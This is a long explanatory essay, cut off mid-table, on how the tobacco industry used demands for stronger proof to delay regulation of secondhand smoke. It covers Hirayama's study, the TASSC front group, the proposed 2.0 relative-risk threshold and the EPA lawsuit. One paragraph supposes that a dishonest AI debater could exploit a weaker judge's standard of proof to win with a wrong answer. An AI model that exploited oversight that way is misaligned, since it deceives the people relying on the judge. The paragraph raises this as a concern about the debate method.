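# Demands for proof as a delaying tactic: the tobacco "sound science" campaign, the Data Quality Act, and the same risk in AI debate

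## Who must prove what, and why delay has value

Asking for stronger evidence is an ordinary part of science, law and government, but it can also be used to put off a decision. The best-documented example is the long dispute over secondhand smoke. In the 1990s the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran much of the "sound science" campaign, a lobbying and public-relations effort to raise the standard of proof for health risks. Two American laws grew partly out of that campaign. The Shelby Amendment of 1998 opened data from federally funded research to freedom-of-information requests, and the Data Quality Act of 2000 lets affected parties ask federal agencies to correct information they publish. Supporters, including some with no product to protect, defend both laws on grounds of accountability.

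### Burden, standard and two kinds of error

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker accepts a claim. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A plaintiff in a civil suit usually carries the burden too, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

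Regulators place the burden of proof differently for different products. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective, so doubt delays its sale. Cigarettes were already on sale, and anyone who wanted to restrict smoking in offices had to make the case for it, so doubt delayed the restrictions.

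A regulator can make two mistakes: acting on a false alarm or failing to act on a real harm. For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard of proof means fewer false alarms but more missed harms, and only better evidence reduces both. The right standard therefore depends on the loss from a false alarm, C, and the loss from a missed harm, H. If the harm is real with probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)C from acting and pH from not acting, so acting has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than C/(C + H). If the two losses are equal, the regulator should act when the harm is more likely than not. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above one in ten is enough.

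The arithmetic leaves out the option of waiting for another study. Waiting makes sense when the study could change the decision and little damage will occur in the meantime, so a request for more evidence is often reasonable.

### Hirayama's study of smokers' wives

Most of the evidence in the secondhand-smoke dispute came from epidemiology, the study of disease in whole populations. The paper that did most to start the dispute, *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (Hirayama, 1981), drew on a large Japanese survey. In 1965 some 1,500 interviewers, mostly public health nurses and midwives, surveyed residents aged 40 and over in 29 health districts. They reached 94.8% of these residents, about 264,000 people, according to *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* (Akiba and Kinjo, 2020). Husbands and wives answered separately, and researchers then checked the death records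 every year. Hirayama identified the 91,540 married women who did not smoke and grouped them by their husbands' smoking habits. Over 14 years, 174 of these women died of lung cancer.

| Husband's smoking | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 wives a year, adjusted for age and occupation | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or occasional | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1 to 19 cigarettes a day | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
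| 20 or more a day | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, here 18.1 ÷ 8.7 = 2.08. A value of 1.0 means no difference. The ratio does not show how rare the disease is. Wives of heavy smokers had about twice the risk, or roughly nine extra deaths a year per 100,000 women, too few for any family or family doctor to notice.

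A confidence interval expresses how far chance could have moved a result. Researchers usually calculate a 95% interval, using a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval for a relative risk includes 1.0, chance alone could plausibly account for the difference, and they call the result statistically non-significant. Hirayama printed no intervals, but he reported that if husbands' smoking made no difference, a trend as strong as his would turn up by chance about once in a thousand studies (p = 0.00097). The precision of his study depends mainly on the number of deaths, 174 among 91,540 women, and his death counts allow a rough calculation of the intervals. For a ratio *R* based on *a* deaths in one group and *b* in the other, the interval runs from *R* divided by e^(1.96√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)) to *R* multiplied by the same factor. For 56 and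 32 deaths the factor is about 1.54, so the interval for the relative risk of 2.08 is roughly 1.35 to 3.2. For the lighter smokers' wives it is about 1.07 to 2.4, which only just excludes 1.0.

A confidence interval does not protect against confounding, where some other factor goes along with the exposure and itself causes the disease. City men might smoke more than farmers, and city air might cause lung cancer. Hirayama therefore looked at farming and non-farming families separately, and found a rising risk in both. Among farming couples whose husbands were 40 to 59 at the start, the relative risks were 3.17 and 4.57. He also tested the husbands' drinking, which made no significant difference (1.00, 1.13 and 1.18, p = 0.396). He found no link between husbands' smoking and their wives' deaths from stomach cancer, cervical cancer or heart disease, and took this as a sign that the effect was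 specific to the lungs. But California's environmental agency concluded in 2005 that secondhand smoke does cause deaths from heart disease, so his null result, based on 406 heart deaths, was probably a false negative.

### Why a critic can always ask for more

To get something like laboratory proof, an experimenter would have to assign women at random to smoking and non-smoking husbands and then wait fourteen years, which nobody can do. Epidemiologists instead compare groups that formed by themselves, and these differ in more ways than a researcher can measure. She can adjust for the differences she has measured, but a critic can always name another.

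Some statisticians complained that Hirayama had not described how he adjusted for age, and that he had grouped couples by the husband's age instead of the wife's. Others confirmed his calculations, and later analyses by different methods gave similar results. Misreporting was a harder problem. Smokers tend to marry smokers, as the 1986 article *Passive smoking* pointed out, so if a few women who smoked told interviewers that they did not, their cancers would make their husbands' smoke look more dangerous than it was. The same article also noted that everybody breathes some tobacco smoke, so even the "unexposed" group is exposed, and the comparison understates the harm.

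Lee (1991), in *Lung cancer and passive smoking*, argued that epidemiologists cannot reliably establish relative risks as small as those reported for passive smoking. He cited misreporting, confounding, poorly chosen comparison groups and journals' tendency to publish positive results. When Lee made the case in a book, Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, complained that it did not disclose his consultancy to the tobacco industry. The complaint is fair, because readers should have had that information, but it does not answer the point about misreporting, whose merit does not depend on whether the industry paid Lee.

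Repeated studies answered the critics, as far as anything did. According to a table in the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* (2006), the Surgeon General's office had three studies in 1982 and judged the evidence "not sufficient to conclude" that passive smoking causes lung cancer. So a public health office, and not only the tobacco industry, was asking for more evidence. By 1986 there were 13 studies, and the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes the disease. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* (Hackshaw, Law and Wald, 1997) pooled 37 studies with 4,626 cases and put the relative risk of living with a smoker at 1.24, with an interval of 1.13 to 1.36. The 2006 report pooled 52 studies and found a relative risk of 1.21 (1.13 to 1.30). In 2026, *Indoor Air Pollution and Lung Cancer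 Risk* combined four studies that, like Hirayama's, followed people over time, and found 1.44 (1.19 to 1.74).

The first figures did run high, as critics said, but the effect is real. Smoke from the burning end of a cigarette contains the same carcinogens that smokers inhale, and studies in several countries, with different habits and different sources of error, kept finding an increased risk. However, a pooled estimate of 1.21 is below 2.0, the threshold that Philip Morris later tried to write into the rules for evidence. If the true value is 1.21, no number of further studies would raise it above that threshold.

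### From studies to a rule, and where objections enter

Even an undisputed study does not settle what an agency should do. The law professor Wendy Wagner describes the path from research to regulation as a zigzag between science and policy. Her example in *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003) is a limit on a pollutant in drinking water. With the legal procedure added, the steps are roughly as follows.

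1. Congress or the agency chooses how much risk to tolerate, for instance one cancer among a million people exposed. No experiment can make that choice.
2. Agency staff gather the studies, which for many pollutants means high-dose tests on mice, and decide whether to count all tumours or only malignant ones.
3. From the tests they take the dose at which half the mice develop tumours. This is a scientific finding in the strict sense.
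4. They then extrapolate from high doses to the low doses that people meet, and from mice to humans. Science narrows the plausible methods here, but it rarely leaves only one.
5. The staff write a risk assessment, a document that estimates how much harm each level of exposure does. Outside scientists may review it.
6. The agency proposes a rule, takes comments from the public and issues a final version with its reasons.
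7. Opponents can ask a court to set the rule aside as arbitrary and capricious on the record before the agency.

People can object at nearly every point. Anyone can submit comments, which the agency must address. Under the Shelby Amendment, parties can request the data behind published, federally funded studies that the agency used. Under the Data Quality Act, they can petition to have a study excluded as unreliable, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and perhaps take the complaint to court. An objector needs only to raise a doubt about a study, but settling that doubt takes money, time and the cooperation of the original researchers.

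Some of these objections improve the result. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared its 1992 assessment of secondhand smoke, the tobacco industry attacked its choice of studies, its statistics and its handling of confounding. Bero, a critic of the industry, writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that some of the criticisms were valid and that the EPA's revisions made the report better, but that the volume of comments probably delayed it.

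Critics also have a complaint that better studies would not resolve. Wagner faults agencies for presenting policy choices, such as the method of extrapolation in step 4, as scientific findings. Opponents who then attack the science instead of the policy choice are making a mistake that the agency invited. She also notes that companies have little reason to study the harms of their own products, since the results may bring stricter rules as easily as looser ones. Some of the gaps in the evidence that an industry complains about are therefore ones it chose not to fill.

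### What a delay is worth

Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million a year, and a $5 million challenge delays it by one year. The challenge saves the industry twenty times what it cost, even if it has no chance of defeating the rule. More generally, if a rule costs a firm k a year, an objection is worth making whenever kD + qV > c, where D is the delay in years, q is the chance of defeating the rule for good, V is what the firm would gain from that beyond the delay, and c is the cost of objecting. When kD alone exceeds c, the merits of the objection hardly affect the firm's decision. Other groups can gain from delay too, such as an environmental group that holds up the repeal of a ban it supports.

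Bero describes how an industry can also slow regulation without a formal challenge, and without winning any argument, by keeping a controversy visible. Policymakers act most readily when experts appear to agree, and scientists always have uncertainties to report. Sponsoring research and criticising other people's is expensive, which favours corporations over public health groups with smaller budgets.

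Delay can also work against the people who seek it. The tobacco industry answered Hirayama's paper with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that reached an estimated 80% of Americans, and the controversy attracted other epidemiologists who wanted to see who was right. Ong and Glantz (2000), in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*, credit that controversy for the 13 studies that existed by 1986. Perhaps some of those scientists would have done the work anyway. Still, five years passed between the first paper and the official verdict, and for part of that time disinterested scientists also wanted more evidence.

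### How the industry's intentions came to light

A stalling reviewer can raise the same objections as a sincere one, so the objections are poor evidence of motive. The tobacco companies' internal documents are better evidence. Whistle-blowers circulated some of them in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the companies settled a suit by the state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield, then signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. These settlements released millions of documents, and the University of California, San Francisco now keeps an archive of more than 19 million.

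Notes from a February 1988 meeting of the British tobacco industry in London describe a Philip Morris plan to set up teams of scientists around the world, under national coordinators and American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive". Ong and Glantz quote a July 1981 memorandum from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, according to which Hirayama was a good scientist, his paper was correct, and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, knew this when it attacked the paper. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, Hong and Bero document the industry's attempt to produce a credible rival study.

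Such papers show what their writers believed and wanted. The 1981 memorandum is at best a report of what the scientists thought, because one of the two names on it is that of J. K. Wells, a company lawyer. The papers cannot establish whether a particular criticism was sound, how many months of delay the campaign caused, or whether every consultant who took the money knew the plan.

The companies also helped to make the collection incomplete. Lawyers at Brown & Williamson devised ways to bring scientific reports under legal privilege, and in 1986 Wells advised that the parent company, British American Tobacco, should stop producing research abroad that could help plaintiffs. The closest readers of the documents have mostly been public health researchers; Bero's grants came from the American Cancer Society and a Californian programme on tobacco-related disease. Few other industries, asbestos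 among them, have had to open their files, so when a chemical or energy company asks for more proof, outsiders can usually judge only by the request itself.

The same problem may arise in AI debate, a proposed way to supervise capable AI systems in which two of them argue about an answer before a less capable AI judge. Some true claims will be too intricate for the judge to check. If the judge gives those claims less credit, or none, it sets a standard of proof, and the AI arguing for the wrong answer gains whenever a true claim fails to meet it. Such a rule might protect the judge from bluffing, or it might let the dishonest debater use the tobacco companies' method.

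## The Philip Morris campaign to change the standard of proof

For ten years after Hirayama's paper, the tobacco companies fought the research on secondhand smoke one study at a time. Their consultants wrote to journals and testified at hearings, and their lawyers managed a rival study in Japan. But new studies kept appearing, and each needed its own rebuttal. A minimum standard for all studies would let the companies dismiss the existing research at once, along with future studies. In the 1990s Philip Morris tried to establish one. *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) reconstructs the attempt from the company's internal documents.

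### A standard "for all products"

In December 1992 the EPA classified secondhand smoke as a Group A carcinogen, its category for substances known to cause cancer in people. On 25 January 1993 Philip Morris staff drew up a four-page list of goals, which Landman summarised in *Indoor Air Quality* for the American Lung Association of Colorado. One goal was to draft legislation, aimed at the EPA's appropriations bills, that would make guidelines on risk assessment binding on the agency. Another was to stir up debate about the integrity of the EPA's science through conferences and think-tank reports. Congress later passed the Shelby Amendment and the Data Quality Act as riders to appropriations acts, but those laws concern data and published information, while the 1993 proposal concerned risk assessment.

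Three weeks after the list, Ellen Merlo, a senior vice president, wrote to the chief executive, William Campbell. According to SourceWatch's *Junk Science (Doc Index)*, a wiki of tobacco documents, she said the two overriding objectives were to discredit the EPA report and to get the agency to adopt a risk-assessment standard "for all products". A standard for tobacco alone would have looked like a favour to tobacco, and no other industry would have had a reason to support it. Rampton and Stauber, in *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*, quote a company strategy paper whose writer similarly thought the EPA's credibility was "defeatable, but not on the basis of ETS alone", and wanted all the agency's enemies to attack it at once.

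Neal Cohen, a vice president of the public relations firm APCO Associates, described the same method in explaining how the firm built a coalition for Philip Morris on another issue, lawsuit reform. Tobacco Tactics' *APCO Associates* quotes his advice to "enlarge the scope of the conflict" so that more people join in.

### The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition

Philip Morris hired APCO to build the wider alliance. The firm warned its client that industry spokespeople were "not always credible or appropriate messengers", however strong their arguments, and proposed a national coalition that would attack "junk science" in government. According to DeSmog's *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)*, APCO asked for $150,000 in fees and $75,000 for the coalition's costs. It later received a retainer of $37,500 a month. The planners first considered the name Restoring Integrity to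 Science Coalition. They then chose Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which resembled the name of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and added "The" when they noticed the acronym, making it TASSC.

The supporters APCO had recruited by June 1993 included a lumber company in Philadelphia, a feed mill in Sioux Falls, a seafood firm in Florida and a recording studio in Las Cruces, as well as researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh. Larger companies also joined, including Exxon, General Motors, Dow Chemical, 3M and Procter & Gamble. By 1995 a seat on the steering committee cost $10,000 and an individual membership $100. Philip Morris had budgeted $880,000 for TASSC in 1994, the equivalent of 88 steering-committee seats.

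The campaign's purpose is clearest in APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993), whose aims did not depend on any particular study being wrong. The firm wanted to make "unsound science" a public issue and to prepare a grassroots movement to help Philip Morris nationally and in target states. It also wanted reporters to turn to TASSC when they doubted a study, and ordinary people to question "the validity of scientific studies".

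APCO planned to stay out of Washington and New York at first. It reasoned that reporters in smaller cities would challenge the messages less and that opponents concentrated their efforts in the big markets. In choosing cities, it considered where Philip Morris had political business in 1994 and whether a credible local member could give the story a local angle. The tour would cost from $59,100 for three cities to roughly $90,000 for eight. Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, toured as the coalition's chairman, and APCO budgeted $5,000 a month to pay him.

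Philip Morris hid its role in TASSC in several ways. One of its media managers supplied a list of friendly reporters, but the company had someone else call them to remove any link. APCO's tasks included finding outside money to make Philip Morris less visible as the main funder. If a journalist asked, the company would admit to being a corporate member, refuse to name a sum, and pass the caller to a freephone number that an APCO employee answered. It also drafted the answer "No, not at all" to the question of whether it had created TASSC as a front group. When a radio interviewer in Denver asked Carruthers who was paying, he replied that the coalition was not out to defend the chemical, car, petroleum or tobacco industry, only to see that sound science was used.

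Rampton and Stauber wrote as campaigners against the public relations industry, and DeSmog is also a campaigning website. But their account of the launch relies on the firms' own memos, and APCO's plan contains the passages about smaller markets that Rampton and Stauber quote. The memos' claims of success are less trustworthy, because APCO was selling a service. SourceWatch's *TASSC (Doc. Index)*, for instance, records that APCO told Philip Morris before the launch that it had 300 supporters. It is unknown how many of them did more than allow the use of their names.

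Many of the supporters probably meant what they said. The biochemist Bruce Ames, who sat on TASSC's advisory board, had argued for years that regulators exaggerated the cancer risk from traces of pesticide, and his reasons had nothing to do with cigarettes. But the secrecy misled the public about how the coalition had formed. A listener in Dallas who heard that scientists, manufacturers and a former governor had banded together would naturally conclude that they had done so independently, and would take the coalition's existence as a small piece of evidence that government science was in trouble. It was not evidence of that, because a cigarette company had organised the group to help fight smoking bans.

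TASSC's press releases covered asbestos, dioxin, radon in drinking water and the apple pesticide Alar, and many did not mention tobacco. In one paid article it reminded readers that the former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop had seen no likely harm from Alar, then said that no study had shown secondhand smoke to cause cancer. A casual reader could have concluded that Koop doubted the evidence on smoke, when he was one of its best-known advocates and had issued the 1986 report. TASSC also lobbied, and a 1994 Philip Morris memo, reproduced in the Climate Investigations Center's *Advancement of Sound Science Coalition*, lists it among the company's tools for affecting legislation. In April 1995 APCO reported that the coalition had been supporting regulatory reform bills in Congress and placing opinion pieces under the names of scientists and state legislators.

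### From the chemical industry's draft to a 2.0 threshold

A publicity campaign could make people suspicious of studies, but Philip Morris needed a written standard to stop agencies from relying on them. The chemical industry already had one. Laboratories that test drugs and chemicals work under rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which the Food and Drug Administration introduced in 1978 after inspectors found falsified animal tests. In 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association published an equivalent for population studies, Good Epidemiology Practices, or GEP. It covered the conduct of research, such as writing a protocol before the work begins, checking data quality and keeping proper records. Few epidemiologists would object to any of that. According to SourceWatch's *Good Epidemiology Practices*, the consultant George Carlo wrote the original draft. SourceWatch's *GEP (SGDoc 1998)*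 also names him and the Philip Morris lawyer David Bushong as creators of the tobacco company's later project.

In 1994 scientists at Philip Morris proposed to improve the chemical manufacturers' text, and the company's European office saw that it could use the revised text against a large study of secondhand smoke then under way. The company wanted the standards to be mandatory, so that officials could not consider a study that failed them. It also added a requirement that policymakers disregard relative risks below 2.0 as too weak to justify action. With this addition, a study could follow all of the chemical manufacturers' rules on research methods and still be thrown out because it found a relative risk of 1.5.

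According to SourceWatch, Philip Morris then planned to present the finished standard at a conference where industry-friendly scientists were in the majority, have them ratify it, and take it to Congress and the European parliaments as what epidemiologists had agreed. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), the university's announcement of the Ong and Glantz paper, reports seminars on GEP in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. The seminars looked independent and included other industries and issues, but Ong and Glantz found a connection to Philip Morris in every case.

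One of the organisers was Federal Focus, a group run by two former Reagan administration officials, Thorne Auchter and James Tozzi. Tozzi's consulting firm had already received an estimated $300,000 from Philip Morris for its work on the EPA assessment in 1992. A Federal Focus meeting in London produced the London Principles, criteria for judging epidemiological evidence. Much of their content resembles the advice in any epidemiology textbook. The objection to them is that their sponsor wanted to turn sensible questions about a study into conditions that a single study could hardly ever meet.

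Philip Morris put most of its effort into Europe, where few governments had yet acted on secondhand smoke. The company knew it was short of time. In the *Smoking Restrictions 3 Year Plan 1994-1996*, its European staff cited a March 1993 survey in which 82% of Europeans favoured restrictions on smoking in public places, but only 52% believed that other people's smoke endangered health. Many people wanted restrictions because they disliked the smoke, and an official finding that it caused cancer would have given governments a much stronger reason to act.

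### The European study of 1998

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer research arm of the World Health Organization, was likely to produce such a finding. In 1988 it had begun a study in several European countries that compared 650 lung-cancer patients who had never smoked with 1,542 similar people without the disease, and asked both groups about their exposure to other people's smoke at home and at work. Ong and Glantz reported in *The Lancet* in 2000 that the study cost about $2 million over ten years, and that Philip Morris planned to spend that much on its response in a single year.

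The IARC researchers published their results in 1998. People married to a smoker had 1.16 times the risk of lung cancer (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.44), and people exposed at work had 1.17 times the risk (0.94 to 1.45). Both intervals included 1.0, which means no difference in risk, so the study alone could not rule out chance. Some months earlier, a British Sunday newspaper had obtained the results and announced that passive smoking did not cause cancer.

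That reading was wrong, because a non-significant result is not evidence that the true relative risk is 1.0. The interval for spouses is as compatible with a 30% increase as with no increase, and the best estimate, 1.16, is close to the 1.24 that Hackshaw, Law and Wald had found by pooling earlier studies. The sensible response is to pool the new study with the earlier ones and recalculate the estimate.

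Under the 2.0 rule, adding more data would have been pointless. If IARC had studied ten times as many people and found the same 1.16, the interval would have narrowed to about 1.08 to 1.24, and chance would no longer have been a plausible explanation. Officials would still have had to disregard the result. Hirayama's 2.08 for wives of heavy smokers would have passed, but his 1.61 for wives of lighter smokers would have failed.

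### The sincere case for caution about weak associations

People with no connection to tobacco also distrusted small relative risks. In 1995 Marcia Angell, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told the journal *Science* that as a rule of thumb she looked for a relative risk of three or more before accepting a paper, a stricter threshold than Philip Morris's.

They had good reasons. A study needs many more deaths to distinguish a small effect from chance than a large one. With the formula used for Hirayama's intervals, and equal numbers of deaths in the two groups, the confidence interval excludes 1.0 once each group has more than 16 deaths if the observed relative risk is 2.0, but only after more than 230 if it is 1.2. Still, with enough money and time, researchers can solve that problem by running larger studies or pooling small ones.

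Bias is more serious, because it does not shrink as a study grows. Lee and others worried that some smokers would be recorded as non-smokers because they misreported their habit. Suppose that secondhand smoke has no effect and that smokers have ten times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose also that, among wives recorded as non-smokers, 1% of those married to non-smokers and 3.4% of those married to smokers secretly smoke. Misreporting alone would then give the smokers' wives an apparent relative risk of (0.966 + 0.034 × 10) ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × 10), or 1.2. To create a relative risk of 2.0 in the same way, about 13% of the smokers' wives would have to be hiding the habit, and a careful researcher would probably notice that.

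Modest errors in a study can produce a small relative risk but are unlikely to produce a large one. An epidemiologist who sees a relative risk of 1.2 in a single study of a newly suspected cause is therefore right to wait for more evidence.

### Why a fixed cut-off does not follow

The argument about bias implies that a small relative risk needs more support from other evidence. Researchers can measure the bias, for example by testing people who say they do not smoke for nicotine. They can also check whether risk rises with dose and whether studies in countries with different habits agree. Hackshaw, Law and Wald corrected their estimate for misreporting, diet and smoke exposure in the comparison group. The corrections nearly cancelled out, changing the estimate from 1.24 to 1.26. Under a fixed cut-off of 2.0, nobody would have had a reason to do this work, because no lower estimate could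 count.

Angell said she was most demanding when a finding was new or biologically implausible. The link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer was neither, because inhaled tobacco smoke was already known to cause lung cancer. Philip Morris also had evidence from a German laboratory it had bought in 1970, whose scientists found that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales. According to Bero, the company did not publish those studies. According to UCSF's account, a risk assessment should weigh all the evidence about a substance, not only the epidemiology. A threshold for population studies alone leaves out the laboratory evidence, which in this case supported the epidemiology.

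A cut-off on relative risk also does not account for how many people are harmed, which depends just as much on how common the disease is and how many people are exposed. In the two invented cases below, a regulator who followed the 2.0 rule would act on the smaller harm and ignore the larger.

| | Weak effect, many people | Strong effect, few people |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 30 million | 200,000 |
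| Deaths per 100,000 a year without exposure | 10 | 1 |
| Relative risk | 1.2 | 5 |
| Deaths a year without exposure | 3,000 | 2 |
| Deaths a year with exposure | 3,600 | 10 |
| Extra deaths a year | 600 | 8 |
| Under the 2.0 rule | Disregard | Consider |

The relative risk also falls as the background rate rises. An exposure that kills two more people in every 100,000 has a relative risk of 3.0 if the disease would otherwise kill one, and 1.2 if it would otherwise kill ten. The rule would therefore be weakest against harms that add to common diseases, such as heart disease, where a small percentage increase means many deaths.

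Even if the weak effect in the table has only a one-in-four chance of being real, the expected number of deaths is 150 a year, to be weighed against the cost of acting. A cut-off on relative risk in effect treats that chance as zero for any effect below it, whatever the evidence.

American civil courts have a sensible use for the number 2.0. A plaintiff who blames a chemical for her illness must show that the chemical more likely than not caused it. If exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, more than half of the exposed patients would not have fallen ill without it, so a relative risk above 2.0 meets that standard. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a drug for morning sickness. In the first column of the table, 600 of the 3,600 deaths among exposed people are due to the exposure, or one in six, so by this reasoning no widower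 could prove that smoke had probably killed his wife. But smoke would still have killed 600 people, and a regulator deciding on a smoking ban needs to know that total but doesn't need to know which people they were.

### British American Tobacco and "structured risk assessment"

British American Tobacco (BAT), the British-based rival of Philip Morris, watched the GEP campaign closely and from 1995 considered a broader one. Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks traced this effort through the company's papers in a panel in Bero's chapter. BAT's managers wanted European Union law to require "structured risk assessment", with strict rules for judging epidemiological and animal data, before officials could regulate a risk. They believed such a law would rule out smoking restrictions based on health claims. One document describes the difficulty as persuading governments to put "scientific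 rigour" ahead of policy considerations and judgement.

BAT wanted to remove the policy steps from Wagner's zigzag between science and policy. If the law forbids officials to use judgement, they cannot act while the evidence is incomplete. Smith and her colleagues regard this as a way of undermining the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act on a serious risk before the proof is complete.

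The details of what BAT meant by structured risk assessment remain unknown, because every document whose title suggested it would explain the term had passages blacked out before its release. BAT added a requirement, absent from Philip Morris's campaign, to weigh the economic costs of a measure against its benefits. Lawyers at Covington & Burling, which advised both companies, reported that the European Commission had little interest in risk assessment but was keen to study how its rules affect business. They suggested making risk assessment part of those studies.

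BAT knew that a campaign visibly linked to tobacco would fail, so it worked through the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank well connected to the Commission. Together they recruited oil, chemical and pharmaceutical companies to an invitation-only group called the Risk Forum. In 1997 the member states amended the EU treaty to require the Commission to consult widely and minimise the burden on businesses and others. BAT took this to mean that both kinds of assessment were now compulsory, and called it an important victory.

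The company's opinion of its own success is weak evidence. Many people wanted less burdensome European rules in the 1990s, and Smith and her colleagues claim only that the lobbying contributed to the amendments. It is also legitimate for a company to argue that a regulation should be worth its cost. The Commission's impact assessment guidelines now include guidance on assessing risk, but *Influencing Science*, a reference page on the University of Bath's Tobacco Tactics site, concludes that the industry failed to get criteria for scientific proof written into EU procedure.

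### What the campaign achieved

Philip Morris never got its threshold. Ong and Glantz found no EU resolution on GEP as of late 2000, and Smith and her colleagues knew of none about a decade later. The EPA did not adopt the 2.0 rule either. IARC published its study, and the pooled evidence kept growing until the Surgeon General's 2006 report reached the scientific conclusion the company had feared.

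The campaign did better at making the EPA's conclusion open to dispute. Smith and her colleagues argue that a court challenge kept the EPA assessment in doubt until 2002, and that this delayed laws to protect non-smokers. By the late 1990s the publicity campaign had ended, and the industry turned to Congress, where it had some success with the laws on data access and data quality.

The campaign's vocabulary also lasted. Rampton and Stauber report a survey by Edward Herman, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, of 258 newspaper articles from 1996 to 1998 that used the phrase "junk science". In 62% of them the writer applied it to environmentalists, other critics of corporations or injury lawyers, and in 8% to science that companies had manipulated. We can't tell from the survey how much of this was due to TASSC, since others used the phrase too. Philip Morris International, which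 now sells Philip Morris cigarettes outside the United States, has used the phrase recently, according to Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*. The company funded that foundation. When New Zealand's parliament considered a ban on smoking in cars with children in 2019, the head of a research centre that the foundation supported told the health committee that scientific studies "have not proven" that smoke in a car causes disease.

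## The court challenge to the EPA's secondhand-smoke assessment

The EPA formally released its assessment of secondhand smoke on 7 January 1993. In June, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and four other plaintiffs, among them a tobacco growers' cooperative, asked a federal court in North Carolina to strike it down. The companies lost after nine and a half years, but for more than four of those years they could say that a federal judge had thrown out the EPA's conclusion. Some of the criticisms that persuaded him were fair.

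### What the EPA concluded

The EPA classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung-cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. It also concluded that children who breathe the smoke have more lung infections, weaker lungs and a higher risk of asthma, according to a 1994 ruling in the case (reproduced on vLex).

EPA staff tabulated studies from several countries but took their main estimate for lung cancer from 11 American ones. Even the agency's critics thought this reasonable, because diet, air pollution and cooking differ so much between countries. Most of these studies, like Hirayama's, grouped non-smoking women by their husbands' smoking. The staff adjusted each result, partly to allow for the misreporting that worried Lee, then pooled them and found a relative risk of 1.19, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35.

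### The critics' case

*Smoke and Mirrors*, a 1993 article by three physicians, Huber, Brockie and Mahajan, set out the objections in a magazine published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The physicians argued only that the published data did not support a definite conclusion, not that secondhand smoke was harmless.

Huber and colleagues began with chemistry. Smokers inhale more than 5,000 identified compounds, but chemists could detect only 50 to 100 of them in the air of ordinary rooms, and only in tiny amounts. Formaldehyde from cigarettes, for example, rarely exceeded 40 micrograms per cubic metre, about the background level in most buildings and far below the accepted limit of 1,500. They therefore thought the EPA was wrong to draw conclusions about bystanders from smokers, and wanted it to identify the harmful chemical and the dose at which it does harm.

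Dilution is a good reason to expect a much smaller risk for bystanders than for smokers, but the demand for a named chemical is too strict. The three physicians wrote that nobody had established which major carcinogen in inhaled smoke causes lung cancer, so by their rule the case against smoking would fail too. Philip Morris could also have helped with the chemistry by publishing its German laboratory's results.

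The best-known objection concerned the 90% interval. Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a lawyer's blog post critical of the agency, recounts that the EPA used the usual 95% interval in its 1990 draft and changed to 90% in later drafts. A 90% interval is narrower, so it excludes 1.0 more easily. The agency explained that it was using a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase in risk and allows a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. The usual two-tailed test allows 2.5% for an apparent increase and 2.5% for an apparent decrease. Smoking was already known to cause lung cancer, so the EPA saw no need to test whether secondhand smoke prevented it.

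Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist on the EPA's Science Advisory Board of outside experts, answered that changing the method midway made the agency appear to want to influence the result. He was right. As the blog's author concedes, a one-tailed test would have been defensible if the EPA had announced it at the start.

Huber and colleagues went further and said that the EPA would have reached a different result with a 95% interval, but the figures they printed do not support this. On a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 1.96 ÷ 1.645, or 1.19, times as wide as a 90% interval. The 90% interval of 1.04 to 1.35 therefore becomes about 1.01 to 1.38, which still narrowly excludes 1.0.

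The choice of studies mattered more. The EPA left out the two newest American studies because they appeared after a cut-off date in 1992. Brownson found a relative risk of 1.00 (95% interval 0.8 to 1.2), and Stockwell found 1.6 (0.8 to 3.0). To see what difference these studies make, one can weight each result by 1/s², where s is the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk, so that precise studies count for more.

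| Studies pooled | Relative risk | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EPA's 11 | 1.19 | 1.04 to 1.35 | 1.01 to 1.38 |
| The EPA's 11 and the two omitted | 1.13 | 1.02 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.27 |

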